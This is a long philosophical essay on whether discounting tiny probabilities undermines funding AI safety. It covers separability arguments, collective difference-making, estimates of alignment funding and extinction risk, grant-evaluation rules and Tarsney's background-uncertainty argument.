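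People who reject fanaticism face a similar problem even without adding up chances across agents. In *Egyptology and Fanaticism*, Wilkinson develops it from an old objection to the view that the best outcome is the one with the highest average welfare. On that view, whether it is good to have a child can depend on how happy the ancient Egyptians were, since their lives affect the average. Wilkinson adapts an argument by Beckstead and Thomas to show how ancient Egypt can also matter to someone who ignores small chances. The table gives an example with invented figures, measured in happy lives.

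| | State 1 (0.9 in a million) | State 2 (0.2 in a million) | Any other state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large project | 1 billion | 0 | 0 |
| Small project | 0 | 1 million | 0 |
| Extra lives in ancient Egypt | 1 million | 0 | 0 |
| Large project and Egypt | 1.001 billion | 0 | 0 |
| Small project and Egypt | 1 million | 1 million | 0 |

The large project is more likely to succeed and would achieve a thousand times as much. A donor who ignores outcomes with a probability below one in a million values both projects at zero, but prefers the large one if she uses expected value to break ties. Now suppose she includes Egypt, where an extra million people may have lived happily. With the large project, the chance of any happy lives is 0.9 in a million, so she still ignores it. With the small project, the chance of a million happy lives is 1.1 in a million, so she counts it. She switches to the small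 project, although neither project can change anything in Egypt.

A donor who uses baseline state discounting avoids the problem in this case because she compares each project with doing nothing, and Egypt is the same either way. But that method can lead her to prefer a dominated option, as in the example of the two space programmes.

### When separability itself fails

These cases would count heavily against discounting if separability were beyond doubt. But Russell (2023), in *On two arguments for fanaticism*, shows that separability cannot hold in general if stochastic dominance does, at least assuming that only the number of happy lives matters.

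Russell's proof uses a lottery W, the St. Petersburg game with prizes of 2, 4, 8, ... happy lives. Lotteries X and Y have the same probabilities as W, but each prize is one life smaller (1, 3, 7, ...). W stochastically dominates both, so it is better than either. By separability, a world with W in our galaxy and W in a distant one must be better than a world with X here and Y there.

Russell then links X and Y with a bonus coin. If it lands heads, X creates one life and Y creates one fewer than twice as many as W. If it lands tails, X and Y swap results. This gives X and Y the right probabilities. The table shows the first three results for each side of the bonus coin.

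| | Heads, toss 1 | Heads, toss 2 | Heads, toss 3 | Tails, toss 1 | Tails, toss 2 | Tails, toss 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| W | 2 | 4 | 8 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| X | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 7 | 15 |
| Y | 3 | 7 | 15 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| W here and W there | 4 | 8 | 16 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
| X here and Y there | 4 | 8 | 16 | 4 | 8 | 16 |

The last two rows are identical, so neither world can be better than the other. Anyone who keeps stochastic dominance must therefore accept that what happens in a distant galaxy sometimes matters to a choice here. The proof also works if things besides the number of lives matter, provided a large enough gain in one galaxy can always make up for a loss in the other.

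One could limit separability to options with finitely many possible outcomes, which excludes W. Russell shows that this version is consistent with stochastic dominance and still supports fanaticism, but doubts there is a good reason to accept it but not the unrestricted version. If distant events are irrelevant, it is hard to see why they should become relevant when they have infinitely many possible outcomes.

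Wilkinson concedes that the unrestricted principle fails and proposes a different limit, that separability should apply only when the distant events are probabilistically independent of the options, as ancient history usually is of present choices. This narrower principle does not apply to Russell's proof, where the same coins decide what happens in both galaxies. It also does not apply to the table about Egypt, where the extra lives exist in exactly the state in which the large project succeeds. It does apply to Asteroid 2, because a hit on one planet is independent of hits on the others. Russell's result therefore does not defend collective difference-making against that case.

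But Wilkinson also shows that the narrower principle and stochastic dominance together imply almost everything that expected value theory does. Someone who accepts both has to give up discounting small probabilities, whether she judges her own chance of success or the group's. A discounter who has already rejected one of them loses little by also adding up other people's chances.

### The either-or argument

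Kosonen doesn't try to settle whether collective difference-making is right, because the main argument doesn't depend on it. In *Tiny probabilities and the value of the far future* (2023), Kosonen defends longtermism, the view that the far future matters most morally, against the objection that each person has only a tiny chance of affecting it. The thesis answers this objection with a dilemma:

- If collective difference-making is plausible, Shivani should count her donation, because she and other donors together have a non-negligible chance of preventing a catastrophe.
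- If it is implausible, discounters have no way out of each-we dilemmas, so discounting is implausible too.

Either way, discounting gives Shivani no good reason to withhold her donation. The argument is strongest for a donor with a low or moderate threshold. With Buffon's threshold of 1 in 10,000, the billion dollars in Kosonen's estimate would still be too little to count. Kosonen also allows that people may be unable to affect some risks even by acting together. For anyone with a threshold of 1 in a million, asteroids are such a risk, so the argument could justify giving to AI safety but not to asteroid detection.

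A discounter could also deny that each-we dilemmas refute a theory. Advice that works badly when everyone follows it might still be right for each person, as a selfish prisoner would say about refusing to cooperate. This reply is less convincing in Asteroid, because the operators fail by a standard they all share. Expected value theory also faces a problem case in Pascal's Hell, where following it leads whole planets to almost certain misery. But unlike the operators, those planets do as well as possible by the standard of the theory they follow.

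Act utilitarians have a more specific objection to adding up everyone's chances. An act utilitarian compares her options by how likely each is to produce various amounts of welfare. The chance that 10 million launches would succeed is not among those probabilities, and she cannot calculate it from them, because she cannot make 10 million launches. To count it, she would need a reason unrelated to the welfare her own act might produce. She can at least use her own options to calculate the difference she makes herself.

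This is a good objection to using rule consequentialism or collective reasons to change an act utilitarian's mind. It is weaker against evidential decision theory, which assesses only the acts available to her but treats them as evidence about what others will do. If the objection succeeds, an act utilitarian who ignores small chances still lets the asteroid hit, which is the other side of Kosonen's dilemma. She can avoid this by following Parfit's advice to multiply the small chance by the number of lives at stake.

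### Is a career in reducing existential risk fanatical?

Effective altruists have argued online about whether it is fanatical for one person to spend a career trying to prevent an existential catastrophe. One participant replied that, if so, many ordinary acts are fanatical too. Buying less chicken helps only if it leads a shop to order one fewer shipment, and that in turn leads a farm to raise fewer birds. A $25 donation to a malaria charity is very unlikely to determine whether the charity can pay for another distribution of nets. Voting and attending a single lecture are also unlikely to make a difference. The participant thought it was a mistake to require each of many very similar actions to have a reasonable chance of success.

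The second participant accepted that voting and activism may be fanatical, but thought that giving regularly or avoiding meat for life is different, because it probably does some good over the decades. The first asked why we should add up one person's donations over a lifetime but not the careers of many people. The first argued that people coordinate both with their future selves and with others, and that the two differ only in degree. The second answered that each of us makes individual choices, so what matters is whether our own actions are fanatical.

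Rough numbers show how much depends on this disagreement. Suppose each chicken someone doesn't buy has a 1 in 1,000 chance of tipping an order (an invented figure). A person who avoids 25 chickens a year for 50 years then has about a 71% chance of tipping at least one. Fifteen votes in presidential elections, at Parfit's 1 in 100 million each, have only a 1 in 7 million chance of deciding one. At Kosonen's rate, a 40-year career in AI safety that costs $100,000 a year lowers the risk of catastrophe by about 1 in 25 million. That supports the first participant's further claim to be more likely to avert a catastrophe than to decide the next presidential election with one vote. But if we ignore chances below one in a million, adding up a lifetime's choices justifies only the diet. Voting and the career pass that threshold only if other people's chances are added too.

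## The alignment field as a whole and the next grant added to it

Anyone who adds up other people's chances needs an estimate of what alignment funding achieves as a whole. Philosophers usually cite the estimate in Greaves and MacAskill's *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021) that $1 billion of spending on AI safety lowers the risk of an existential catastrophe by at least 1 in 100,000. Kosonen used this estimate to work out what Shivani's donation would do. The 2021 working paper later became a chapter of *Essays on Longtermism* (Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad, 2025).

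### Where the 1 in 100,000 comes from

The estimate multiplies the two figures used to evaluate Shivani's donation: a 0.1% chance of an AI catastrophe in the next hundred years, and a 1% cut in that risk from $1 billion of carefully targeted spending. Greaves and MacAskill offer both figures as lower bounds.

Some evidence supports the 0.1%. Greaves and MacAskill cite the 2018 survey of AI researchers and a survey of people at a conference on global catastrophic risks. The median answer in both was 5%, and Greaves and MacAskill chose a figure fifty times lower to be cautious.

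They give no source for the 1% and acknowledge there is "no hard quantitative evidence" on the cost-effectiveness of AI safety work. Nobody can compare worlds with and without alignment research the way bednet charities can compare villages with and without nets.

Greaves and MacAskill answer the charge that their numbers are arbitrary by describing how pessimistic someone would have to be to prefer bednets. If the future will contain only 10¹⁴ people, the risk from AI is 0.001%, and $1 billion removes only 0.001% of that risk, then $100 spent on AI safety saves 0.001 lives, while $100 spent on bednets saves 0.025. They consider this combination of assumptions unreasonable, though they admit that the issue is contentious.

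Someone who ignores probabilities below a threshold can reject the spending under much less pessimistic assumptions. Suppose we keep the 0.1% risk and the 10¹⁴ future people, but assume that $1 billion removes 0.05% of the risk instead of 1%. AI safety spending then saves 5 lives per $100 in expectation, which is still 200 times as many as bednets. But the $1 billion now lowers the risk by only 1 in 2 million, which a donor with a threshold of one in a million would ignore.

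On the original figures, $1 billion clears Condorcet's threshold but reaches only a tenth of Buffon's.

### What the field spends and how large the risk is

The estimate predates most of the field's funding. When Greaves and MacAskill wrote, the only major foundation that focused on AI risk spent less than $30 million a year on it. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* cites an estimate of about $9 million for the whole field in 2017.

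The November 2026 *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* lists 13 funders whose expected giving for 2026 totals about $1.85 billion, up from about $570 million in 2025. Coefficient Giving accounts for more than half of the 2026 total. The totals are rough because some money is counted twice when one funder gives to another, and the OpenAI Foundation has not published the AI grants that make up its expected $250 million. The totals also exclude what AI companies spend on their own safety research.

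The usual source for the size of the risk is a 2023 survey that asked AI researchers for the probability that AI will cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that 1,321 researchers answered, with a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The audience at a Harvard event gave a median answer of around 50% to a similar question, so the result depends heavily on who is asked.

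Wording seems to matter less. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods reports a median of 5% for three versions of the question and 10% for the fourth. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* presents critics' objections to how the survey framed the question. All four versions asked about something like extinction, so their similar medians don't address this objection.

Some prominent figures give higher numbers. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, puts the chance of extinction at 10–20%, and that Elon Musk has put the risk as high as 20%. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, gives a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", which may include outcomes short of extinction.

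The recent expert surveys that report much higher probabilities are about much smaller disasters, so their figures can't replace the 5% in a calculation about extinction. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by 2050. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts assessed 24 risks and gave 18 of them more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years, but a million deaths was enough to count as catastrophic.

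### The price of each threshold today

If the risk is 5% and $1 billion removes 1% of it, the absolute reduction is 0.05 × 0.01 = 1 in 2,000. That is 50 times the reduction Greaves and MacAskill assumed, so reaching each threshold takes a fiftieth of the money. The table also gives results for a risk of 20%, and for the case where the money achieves a hundredth as much.

| Threshold | 5% risk, $1 billion removes 1% of it | 20% risk, $1 billion removes 1% of it | 5% risk, $1 billion removes 0.01% of it |
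|---|---|---|---|
| Monton, 1 in 2 quadrillion | Under 1 cent | Under 1 cent | 9 cents |
| 1 in a trillion | $2 | 50 cents | $200 |
| US regulators, 1 in a million | $2 million | $500,000 | $200 million |
| Condorcet, 1 in 144,768 | $14 million | $3.5 million | $1.4 billion |
| Daniel Bernoulli, 1 in 100,000 | $20 million | $5 million | $2 billion |
| Buffon, 1 in 10,000 | $200 million | $50 million | $20 billion |

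The surveys can help someone choose between a 5% and a 20% risk, which changes the price by a factor of four. They don't measure how much of the risk $1 billion removes, and the table's two figures for that differ by a factor of 100.

If $1 billion removes 1% of a 5% risk, the 13 funders' giving for 2026 lowers the risk by about 1 in 1,100, which is nine times Buffon's threshold. If $1 billion removes only 0.01% of the risk, their giving lowers it by about 1 in 108,000, which is above Condorcet's threshold but below Buffon's. The reduction from the year's giving would fall below one in a million only if $1 billion removed less than about 0.001% of the risk.

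Even at the more hopeful rate, most single grants lower the risk by much less than one in a million. BlueDot Impact, which trains people to work on AI safety, has made 1,276 grants averaging about $7,200, so at that rate each lowers the risk by about 1 in 280 million. The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended 115 grants in its main 2026 round, averaging about $550,000, so each lowers the risk by about 1 in 3.6 million. But Coefficient Giving recently recommended more than $70 million over two years for one research group, Redwood Research, which at the same rate lowers the risk by about 1 in 29,000.

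These calculations assume that the next dollar achieves as much as the average one. Greaves and MacAskill say the neglect of the work is crucial to their argument, and they aren't sure the argument would hold if the world already spent 10% of its income on such work. Suppose instead that each doubling of annual spending removes the same amount of risk. A dollar added to $1.85 billion then does about a sixtieth of the good that a dollar added to $30 million did. If $2 million was once enough to reduce the risk by one in a million, the same reduction would now take about $120 million.

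Returns may not have fallen that much. Coefficient Giving reports that it still finds many opportunities it is excited about. Earlier grants also paid to train people whom today's grants can hire. But if returns are falling, the field's average record will make the next grant look better than it is.

### Societies and individuals

Greaves and MacAskill regard fanaticism as one of the most plausible ways in which their argument could fail. Their comparison with seat belts is meant to answer the worry for societies, but they are less sure about individuals. They doubt that any everyday decision relies on a chance as small as Shivani's 1 in 10 billion without seeming fanatical. (In this passage the working paper gives the cost of a 1 in 100,000 reduction as $10 billion, but the 1 in 10 billion follows only from the $1 billion it uses elsewhere.)

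In a note, they mention a possible exception: fastening a seat belt for a one-mile drive. If the belt prevents a third of deaths, it lowers the risk of dying by about one in a billion. But they suspect that people don't wear seat belts on short trips because of this small reduction in risk.

They therefore accept that discounting small probabilities might defeat the case as it applies to individual donors but not as it applies to societies. They are inclined to trust the intuition about societies and distrust the one about individuals, because psychologists have found that people handle very low probabilities badly.

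A society can also justify the spending without appealing to vast numbers of future people. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?*, starts from what people pay to lower their own chance of dying. At the usual rates, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than annual US GDP per person. In most versions of his model, spending at least 1% of GDP a year on AI risk is worthwhile even if future generations are given no weight, though he notes that this depends on how effective the spending is.

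The same is true of the figures in the table. If $1 billion removes 1% of a 5% risk that everyone alive will die, it saves about 4 million of today's 8 billion people in expectation, or $250 per life. Bednets cost about $4,000 per life. At Greaves and MacAskill's more cautious rate, the cost is $12,500 per life, so their case against bednets does depend on counting future people.

Thornley's *Paper summary* (2022) repeats the working paper's figure of 1 in 100,000, and commenters disagreed about whether acting on so small a chance is fanatical. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah wrote that he knew of nobody working to prevent catastrophe who thought $1 billion would achieve so little, except perhaps two well-known pessimists. He also denied that trying to stop everyone from dying is fanatical when there is a specific and fairly likely way it could happen. Jack Malde replied that the risk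 may be high, but any one person can lower it only very slightly.

Both can be right, since Shah is describing the field and Malde is describing one member of it. The previous section gave reasons why the field's chance might count for its members, but they matter only if that chance is large enough.

### Thorstad's objection to "nontrivial" probabilities

The philosopher David Thorstad, one of the editors of *Essays on Longtermism*, thinks longtermists often assert such chances without justifying them. In *Epistemics (Part 10: The nontrivial probability gambit)* (Thorstad, 2025), he describes a common exchange in which a critic argues that some claim about the future is implausible and has little evidence. The defender offers no new evidence, but replies that the claim surely deserves at least a 1% probability, and that 1% is enough when the stakes are so high.

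Thorstad gives two reasons to resist this. The first is that anybody can invent a high-stakes story. His example is that everyone in the future will be tied up and forced to listen to Christmas carols forever, which he would give a probability below 10⁻¹⁰⁰. The second is that countless detailed stories about the far future exclude one another, so most of them must have tiny probabilities. A defender who wants to give one of them a probability of 1% has to explain why it deserves so much more than the rest.

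He argues mainly against the *time of perils* hypothesis, which holds that the risk of extinction is high now but will soon fall and stay low for a very long time. The hypothesis matters because preventing one catastrophe achieves much less if another soon follows. If the risk stayed at 10% per century, humanity could expect to last only about ten more centuries. With 10 billion lives per century, that is 10¹¹ future lives, compared with the 10²⁴ in Greaves and MacAskill's main estimate.

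Richard Yetter-Chappell, the philosopher whose essay Thorstad quotes at the start, replied in the comments that Thorstad had misread him. His point was that a 1% chance of enormous stakes is enough to make the expected stakes enormous, so a critic has to do more than call the time of perils hypothesis "inconclusive". He meant the numbers only as illustrations, and he thinks the hypothesis is far more credible than endless carols.

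Yetter-Chappell is right that, in an expected value calculation, it makes no practical difference whether the probability is 1% or 0.01% if the stakes are large enough. But someone who ignores small probabilities needs to know the actual probability rather than an illustrative figure, because a factor of 100 can determine whether it counts at all.

Thorstad adds that people can't keep making this move. If a conclusion depends on several independent claims, its probability is the product of theirs. Three claims at 1% each give a probability of one in a million, and eight give 1 in 10¹⁶, which is below even Monton's threshold. Thorstad thinks the probabilities of longtermists' best scenarios can easily get this low, because these scenarios combine claims about present risk, future risk, population and moral theory.

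This is a good objection to counting the vast future, but preventing a catastrophe has other possible benefits. Suppose the field has a 1 in 1,100 chance of preventing one and, if it did, there would be a 1 in 10,000 chance that a vast future would follow. The chance of both is 1 in 11 million. Someone who ignores probabilities below one in a million would ignore that chance, but would still count the 1 in 1,100 chance of saving the people alive today.

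Thorstad also doubts that AI poses a significant near-term risk that people can do much to reduce, which is a more direct challenge to alignment funding. The surveys are some evidence about the risk, although they mostly record opinions. Greaves and MacAskill present the claim that $1 billion removes 1% of the risk as a cautious minimum but give no evidence for it, which is the weakness Thorstad describes.

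### Whether the next project helps at all

Even if the field as a whole lowers the risk, the next project might not. Greaves and MacAskill argue that it is too pessimistic to think AI safety work is as likely to backfire as to succeed. They may be right about the work in general, but funders have to decide on particular projects, and they sometimes disagree about whether a project would do good or harm.

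In 2026 the organization that runs the Survival and Flourishing Fund's grant rounds invited nine participants to join a panel advising on proposed grants whose balance of good and harm was in dispute. It asked them to give a positive or negative opinion, or abstain, on 30 to 35 such grants. The panel cannot veto a grant. Its existence is evidence that experienced people can disagree about whether the same proposed grant would do more good than harm, not just about how large its effect would be.

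Greaves and MacAskill consider a more general worry of this kind. People in the Middle Ages who wanted to improve the distant future might have tried to spread Christianity by force, because they had no idea how important science would become. Today's donors may be missing something equally important. Greaves and MacAskill answer that people can include a category for possibilities they haven't thought of, and should still act on their best estimates. This helps people decide under ignorance, but it doesn't make their estimates more likely to be right.

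Extra money may also have no effect if there are too few grantmakers to spend it. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruitment post for Coefficient Giving, says that dozens of philanthropists hope to put tens of billions of dollars into AI safety and governance over the next several years, but that very few people can find and assess projects for them. It also says that a new grantmaker at Coefficient Giving would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year. If that is right, a $10,000 donation to a large fund could sit unspent, while a good grantmaker could make a large difference by putting other people's money to use.

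### The field's total and the next grant's share

None of this would matter to a donor who judged each grant by the field's chance of success. Suppose the field has a 1 in 1,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe, and someone applies for $50,000 to write a report that nobody will read. The report would not change the field's chance. Judged by that 1 in 1,000 figure, the grant passes every threshold in the table, even though it achieves nothing.

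Adding up the results makes the mistake obvious. If each of BlueDot's 1,276 grants inherited a 1 in 1,000 chance of preventing human extinction, together they would prevent about 1.3 extinctions in expectation, but humanity can go extinct only once.

We can write *F* for the field's chance of preventing a catastrophe without the grant and *m* for the grant's own contribution, so the field's chance with the grant is *F* + *m*. For the unread report, *m* is zero. It is negative for a grant that backfires, even though *F* + *m* may still be far above the threshold.

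Kosonen's collective difference-making avoids this mistake. It uses the group's chance only to decide whether a member may ignore her own, and if she may not, she bases her decision on what her own act would do. Applied to grants, this gives a rule with two parts:

- The field as a whole must have a chance of preventing a catastrophe that is above the threshold.
- The grant must add enough expected value, compared with other uses of the money.

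The rule rejects the unread report because *m* is zero. It accepts Shivani's donation if $10,000 for AI safety does more expected good than $10,000 for bednets, even though her chance of 1 in 10 billion is far below 1 in a million.

### A researcher who lowers the risk by 1 in 10²⁰

*Some thoughts on fanaticism* tests the second part of the rule with an example. In it, donors have already given the best organizations all the money they can use. The next applicant, an independent alignment researcher called Goofus, would lower the risk of existential catastrophe by 1 in 10²⁰. The essayist would treat that reduction as zero and give the money to a charity that helps people now.

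Expected value can favour funding Goofus. Suppose he costs $100,000 (an invented figure), which would save 25 lives if spent on bednets. If 10²⁴ future lives are at stake and he reduces the risk by 1 in 10²⁰, he saves 10²⁴ / 10²⁰ = 10,000 lives in expectation, 400 times as many as the bednets. Thorstad quotes a blogger who credits the same reduction with 10²⁸ extra lives by giving a small probability to a far larger future.

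If the future contains 10¹⁸ people, Greaves and MacAskill's low estimate, Goofus saves only 0.01 lives in expectation, and bednets are better. If we ignore probabilities below a threshold, he is ruled out whichever population estimate is right, because even Monton's threshold is about 44,000 times higher than his probability of 1 in 10²⁰.

The two-part rule funds Goofus if 10²⁴ lives are at stake, because the field easily clears the threshold and he adds more expected value than bednets do. Once the field has passed, a grant only has to beat bednets in expected value, so the rule would accept an even smaller chance if more lives were at stake. It is therefore still fanatical about grants within any field that passes.

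The two-part rule is also harsh on fields that fall below the threshold. Asteroid detection, for example, can never reach one in a million. At Greaves and MacAskill's rate, $100,000 spent on detection lowers the risk of extinction by about 3 in 10¹⁶, which is about 28,000 times as much as Goofus does. The rule still rejects the asteroid grant and funds Goofus, because other people's more useful work brings his field above the threshold.

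### Judging a grant with others like it

The essayist wants to count a $10 donation because it belongs to humanity's wider effort, but not to count Goofus. This requires a reason to exclude Goofus from that effort. In a comment, the essayist suggests that the relevant group is everyone "taking the same action as me", perhaps in different amounts. Goofus could then be grouped only with equally ineffective researchers.

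One way to make this exact is to imagine the whole field's budget going to grants like the one under review. With $1.85 billion, funders could hire 18,500 researchers at $100,000 each. If they were all like Goofus and their effects added up, they would lower the risk by about 1 in 5 quadrillion, which is below Monton's threshold. If each did as well as the average in Greaves and MacAskill's estimate, together they would lower it by 1 in 54,000.

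The table compares the rules across three $100,000 grants, assuming a threshold of one in a million and 10²⁴ future lives. The ordinary researcher lowers the risk by one in a billion.

| Rule | Ordinary researcher | Goofus | Unread report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximize expected value | Fund | Fund | Reject |
| Apply the threshold to each grant | Reject | Reject | Reject |
| Let each grant inherit the field's chance | Fund | Fund | Fund |
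| Two-part rule | Fund | Fund | Reject |
| Two-part rule, plus the whole-budget test | Fund | Reject | Reject |

The two-part rule gives the same answers as maximizing expected value. Adding the whole-budget test gives the answers the essayist wants, but it makes whether Goofus passes depend on the field's budget. With Monton's threshold, he would pass once the budget reached about $4.4 billion, even though his work would be no better. The field could easily reach that budget if philanthropists give the tens of billions they are planning to give. A field with more money should probably become more selective, because it has already funded its best projects.

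For now, a funder can usually reject Goofus without a probability threshold. Funding him has a higher expected value than buying bednets, but an ordinary alignment researcher at the same price lowers the risk 100 billion times as much. Goofus becomes the best choice only after the better projects have run out, which the essayist thinks would require a very different funding landscape from that of 2025.

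It is also hard to see how a reviewer could arrive at 1 in 10²⁰ for a real applicant. Suppose there is a one-in-a-million chance that Goofus is an ordinary researcher whom the reviewer has misjudged. That possibility alone gives him a 1 in 10¹⁵ chance of preventing a catastrophe, which is above Monton's threshold. To bring the figure down to 1 in 10²⁰, the reviewer would have to believe that Goofus's chance of doing harm almost exactly cancels his chance of doing good.

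## Long shots when the rest of the world is uncertain

In *Small Probabilities and High Stakes*, Tarsney argues that being nearly sure of saving someone is a weaker reason to reject Goofus and buy bednets than it seems. A funder who cares how well the world goes overall is very uncertain about that whatever they fund, and saving one life for certain doesn't reduce that uncertainty. If the uncertainty is wide enough, a long shot with a higher expected value can give better odds of reaching any given total value.

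### What $3,500 can buy

Tarsney considers an altruist who can spend $3,500 on either vitamin A supplements or reducing existential risk. According to GiveWell, a charity evaluator, saving a life with the supplements costs about $3,500.

Tarsney's low estimate of what that would achieve starts from a survey of superforecasters, people with a strong record of short-term predictions. Their median estimate was a 1% chance of human extinction by 2100, compared with 6% among experts on the risks. Tarsney assumes that biotechnology accounts for a tenth of the 1%, and that $250 billion would remove 1% of that tenth. A dollar then lowers the risk by

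0.01 × 0.1 × 0.01 / 250 billion = 4 × 10⁻¹⁷.

If humanity stays on Earth for a billion years, with 10 billion lives per century, 10¹⁷ lives are at stake. At the low estimate, each dollar lowers the risk by 4 × 10⁻¹⁷ and so saves four lives in expectation. The high estimate comes from the writer Benjamin Todd, who suggested in 2017 that $100 billion could lower the risk by one percentage point. That is 10⁻¹³ per dollar, or 2,500 times the low estimate. Tarsney acknowledges that such figures are largely guesswork.

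Tarsney discusses Thorstad's doubts about such a long future, but answers that even a 1 in 10¹⁸ chance of a future with 10⁵² lives is worth 10³⁴ lives in expectation. Uncertainty about the size of the future also tends to raise its expected value. If an estimate is equally likely to be ten times too high or ten times too low, the expected value is about five times the estimate.

This reply works only for people who already accept fanatical reasoning, so Tarsney offers another argument for those who don't.

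### How uncertainty can favour the long shot

*Background uncertainty* is uncertainty about good and bad things that a choice cannot affect, such as the lives of animals in the distant past or of beings on other planets. Suppose a donor can save one life for certain or take a 50% chance of saving three. If we ignore background uncertainty, neither option stochastically dominates the other, because the safe option has a better chance of saving at least one life and the gamble has a better chance of saving at least three.

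Suppose the donor cares about the total good in the world, and the rest of the world contributes an unknown amount, measured in lives. This amount may be negative, because some lives contain more suffering than happiness. It has a 1 in 9 chance of being zero, and each step away from zero in either direction is 80% as likely as the one before. The table shows the chance that the total, including the donor's contribution, reaches various levels.

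| Total of at least | Safe option | Long shot |
|---|---|---|
| −10 | 96.2% | 96.4% |
| −5 | 88.3% | 89.0% |
| 0 | 64.4% | 66.4% |
| 1 | 55.6% | 58.0% |
| 3 | 35.6% | 42.0% |
| 5 | 22.8% | 26.9% |
| 10 | 7.5% | 8.8% |

The long shot does better in every row and at every level between and beyond them, so it stochastically dominates the safe option, even though the background is the same for both.

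The chance of saving at least 5 lives in total shows why. If the long shot fails, the donor saves one life fewer than with the safe option, which matters only if the rest of the world saves exactly 4. If it succeeds, the donor saves two more, which matters only if the rest of the world saves 2 or 3. Success and failure are equally likely, so the long shot gives a better chance of reaching 5 as long as the rest of the world is more likely to save 2 or 3 than 4. The same reasoning applies to every total, and in this example any two neighbouring amounts are together more likely than the one just above them.

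Anyone who accepts stochastic dominance must then choose the long shot, however cautious they are. This includes people who use tail discounting, provided they apply it to the total and use the ignored tails to break ties. Quantile discounting cannot favour the safe option, because the long shot is at least as good at every quantile. Naive and state discounting can conflict with stochastic dominance, so people who use them could still refuse the long shot, but that conflict is already one of the main objections to these rules.

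### How wide, how heavy and how improbable

The result depends on how wide the uncertainty is. If each step away from zero were half as likely as the one before, −1 and −2 together would be only 75% as likely as zero. The safe option would then give better odds of reaching any total of 1 or less, and neither option would dominate.

The distribution also needs heavy enough tails, meaning that extreme amounts must not become improbable too quickly. In the example, each step lowers the probability by the same proportion. With a bell curve, each step lowers it by a larger proportion than the last, so however wide the curve is, the long shot gives worse odds of avoiding some extremely bad total.

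*Exceeding Expectations* (Tarsney, 2018) argues that our uncertainty about the total value in the universe has heavy enough tails, for two reasons. First, nobody knows an upper limit on the size of the universe. Second, someone who is unsure which distribution is right should take a weighted average of the candidates, and far enough from the centre, that average behaves like the candidate with the heaviest tails.

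Even with heavy tails, the long shot's chance of success can be too low for it to dominate. In the example, for any negative amount, all the lower amounts together are four times as likely as that amount. Even with an unlimited prize, a long shot that succeeds with probability *p* improves the odds in proportion to 4 × *p* and worsens them in proportion to 1 − *p*, so it can dominate only if *p* is at least 20%. If each step were 99% as likely as the one before, the minimum would be 1%.

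For a long shot with an astronomical prize, Tarsney gives a general approximation:

minimum probability ≈ sure benefit / interquartile range of the background.

The interquartile range is the width of the middle half of the distribution. In the example, the middle half runs from −3 to 3, a width of 6, so the approximation gives 1/6, or 17%, close to the exact 20%.

When the prizes are small compared with the background, however, stochastic dominance ranks gambles almost as expected value does. In one of Tarsney's illustrations, an agent is 95% confident that the background lies within a range of 1,000 lives. A gamble has a 50% chance of killing one person and some chance of saving two. It has a higher expected value than doing nothing if the chance of saving them is above 25%, and it stochastically dominates doing nothing if that chance is above about 25.2%. If the gamble could instead save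 2,000 people, it would have a higher expected value above a 0.025% chance but would dominate only above about 0.3%, a threshold 12 times as high.

### Where alignment grants fall

Tarsney estimates the real width of the background from past life on Earth alone. About 10¹¹ humans and probably more than 10²¹ other vertebrates have lived, and nobody knows whether their lives were good or bad on average. Uncertainty about humans alone amounts to billions of lives. If an average vertebrate counts for at least a ten-thousandth as much as a human, Tarsney thinks the interquartile range is safely at least 10¹⁴ lives. A long shot weighed against saving one life then needs a probability of at least about 1 in 10¹⁴.

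That has to be the probability of both preventing a catastrophe and getting an astronomically good future as a result. Tarsney thinks humanity has at least a 1 in 100 chance of such a future if it survives the century. The table applies this to Tarsney's two estimates and to several rates from earlier sections.

| Use of $3,500 | Reduction in risk | Multiplied by 1 in 100 | Above 10⁻¹⁴? |
|---|---|---|---|
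| Biotechnology, Tarsney's low estimate | 1.4 × 10⁻¹³ | 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁵ | No |
| All extinction risks, Todd's estimate | 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 3.5 × 10⁻¹² | Yes |
| AI safety, Kosonen's rate | 3.5 × 10⁻¹¹ | 3.5 × 10⁻¹³ | Yes |
| AI safety, if $1 billion removes 1% of a 5% risk | 1.8 × 10⁻⁹ | 1.8 × 10⁻¹¹ | Yes |
| AI safety, if $1 billion removes 0.01% of a 5% risk | 1.8 × 10⁻¹¹ | 1.8 × 10⁻¹³ | Yes |
| Asteroid detection | 10⁻¹⁷ | 10⁻¹⁹ | No |
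| Goofus | 3.5 × 10⁻²² | 3.5 × 10⁻²⁴ | No |

Tarsney's own estimates fall on both sides of the limit, but Tarsney expects a careful analysis to favour the long shot. Even a 1% chance that Todd is right would be enough. The AI safety rates all exceed the limit by a factor of more than 15. With a 5% risk, alignment funding would fall below the limit only if $1 billion removed less than about 0.0006% of that risk.

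At the most hopeful AI safety rate, the argument holds without assuming a long future. If only the 8 billion people alive today are at stake, $3,500 saves 14 of them in expectation. Eight billion lives is small compared with a background of 10¹⁴ lives, so the option with the higher expected value dominates.

The width of the background uncertainty matters more than any of these rates. *Exceeding Expectations* uses a more cautious width of 10⁹ lives, which is also closer to the uncertainty of someone who gives no weight to animals. The limit is then about 1 in a billion, and none of the figures in the table's third column reaches it.

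With the wider background, the limit is low enough that Pascal may have to give the mugger his wallet. The wallet's contents were worth one happy day, or about 1/29,000 of a life, so the limit for handing it over is about 3 in 10¹⁹. Pascal gave the mugger a 1 in 10¹⁶ chance of keeping his promise, which is about 300 times higher. If Pascal cares impartially about the total good in the world, accepting the mugger's offer of 1,000 quadrillion happy days stochastically dominates keeping the wallet. But if he thinks the chance is far enough below the limit, he can refuse however much the mugger promises.

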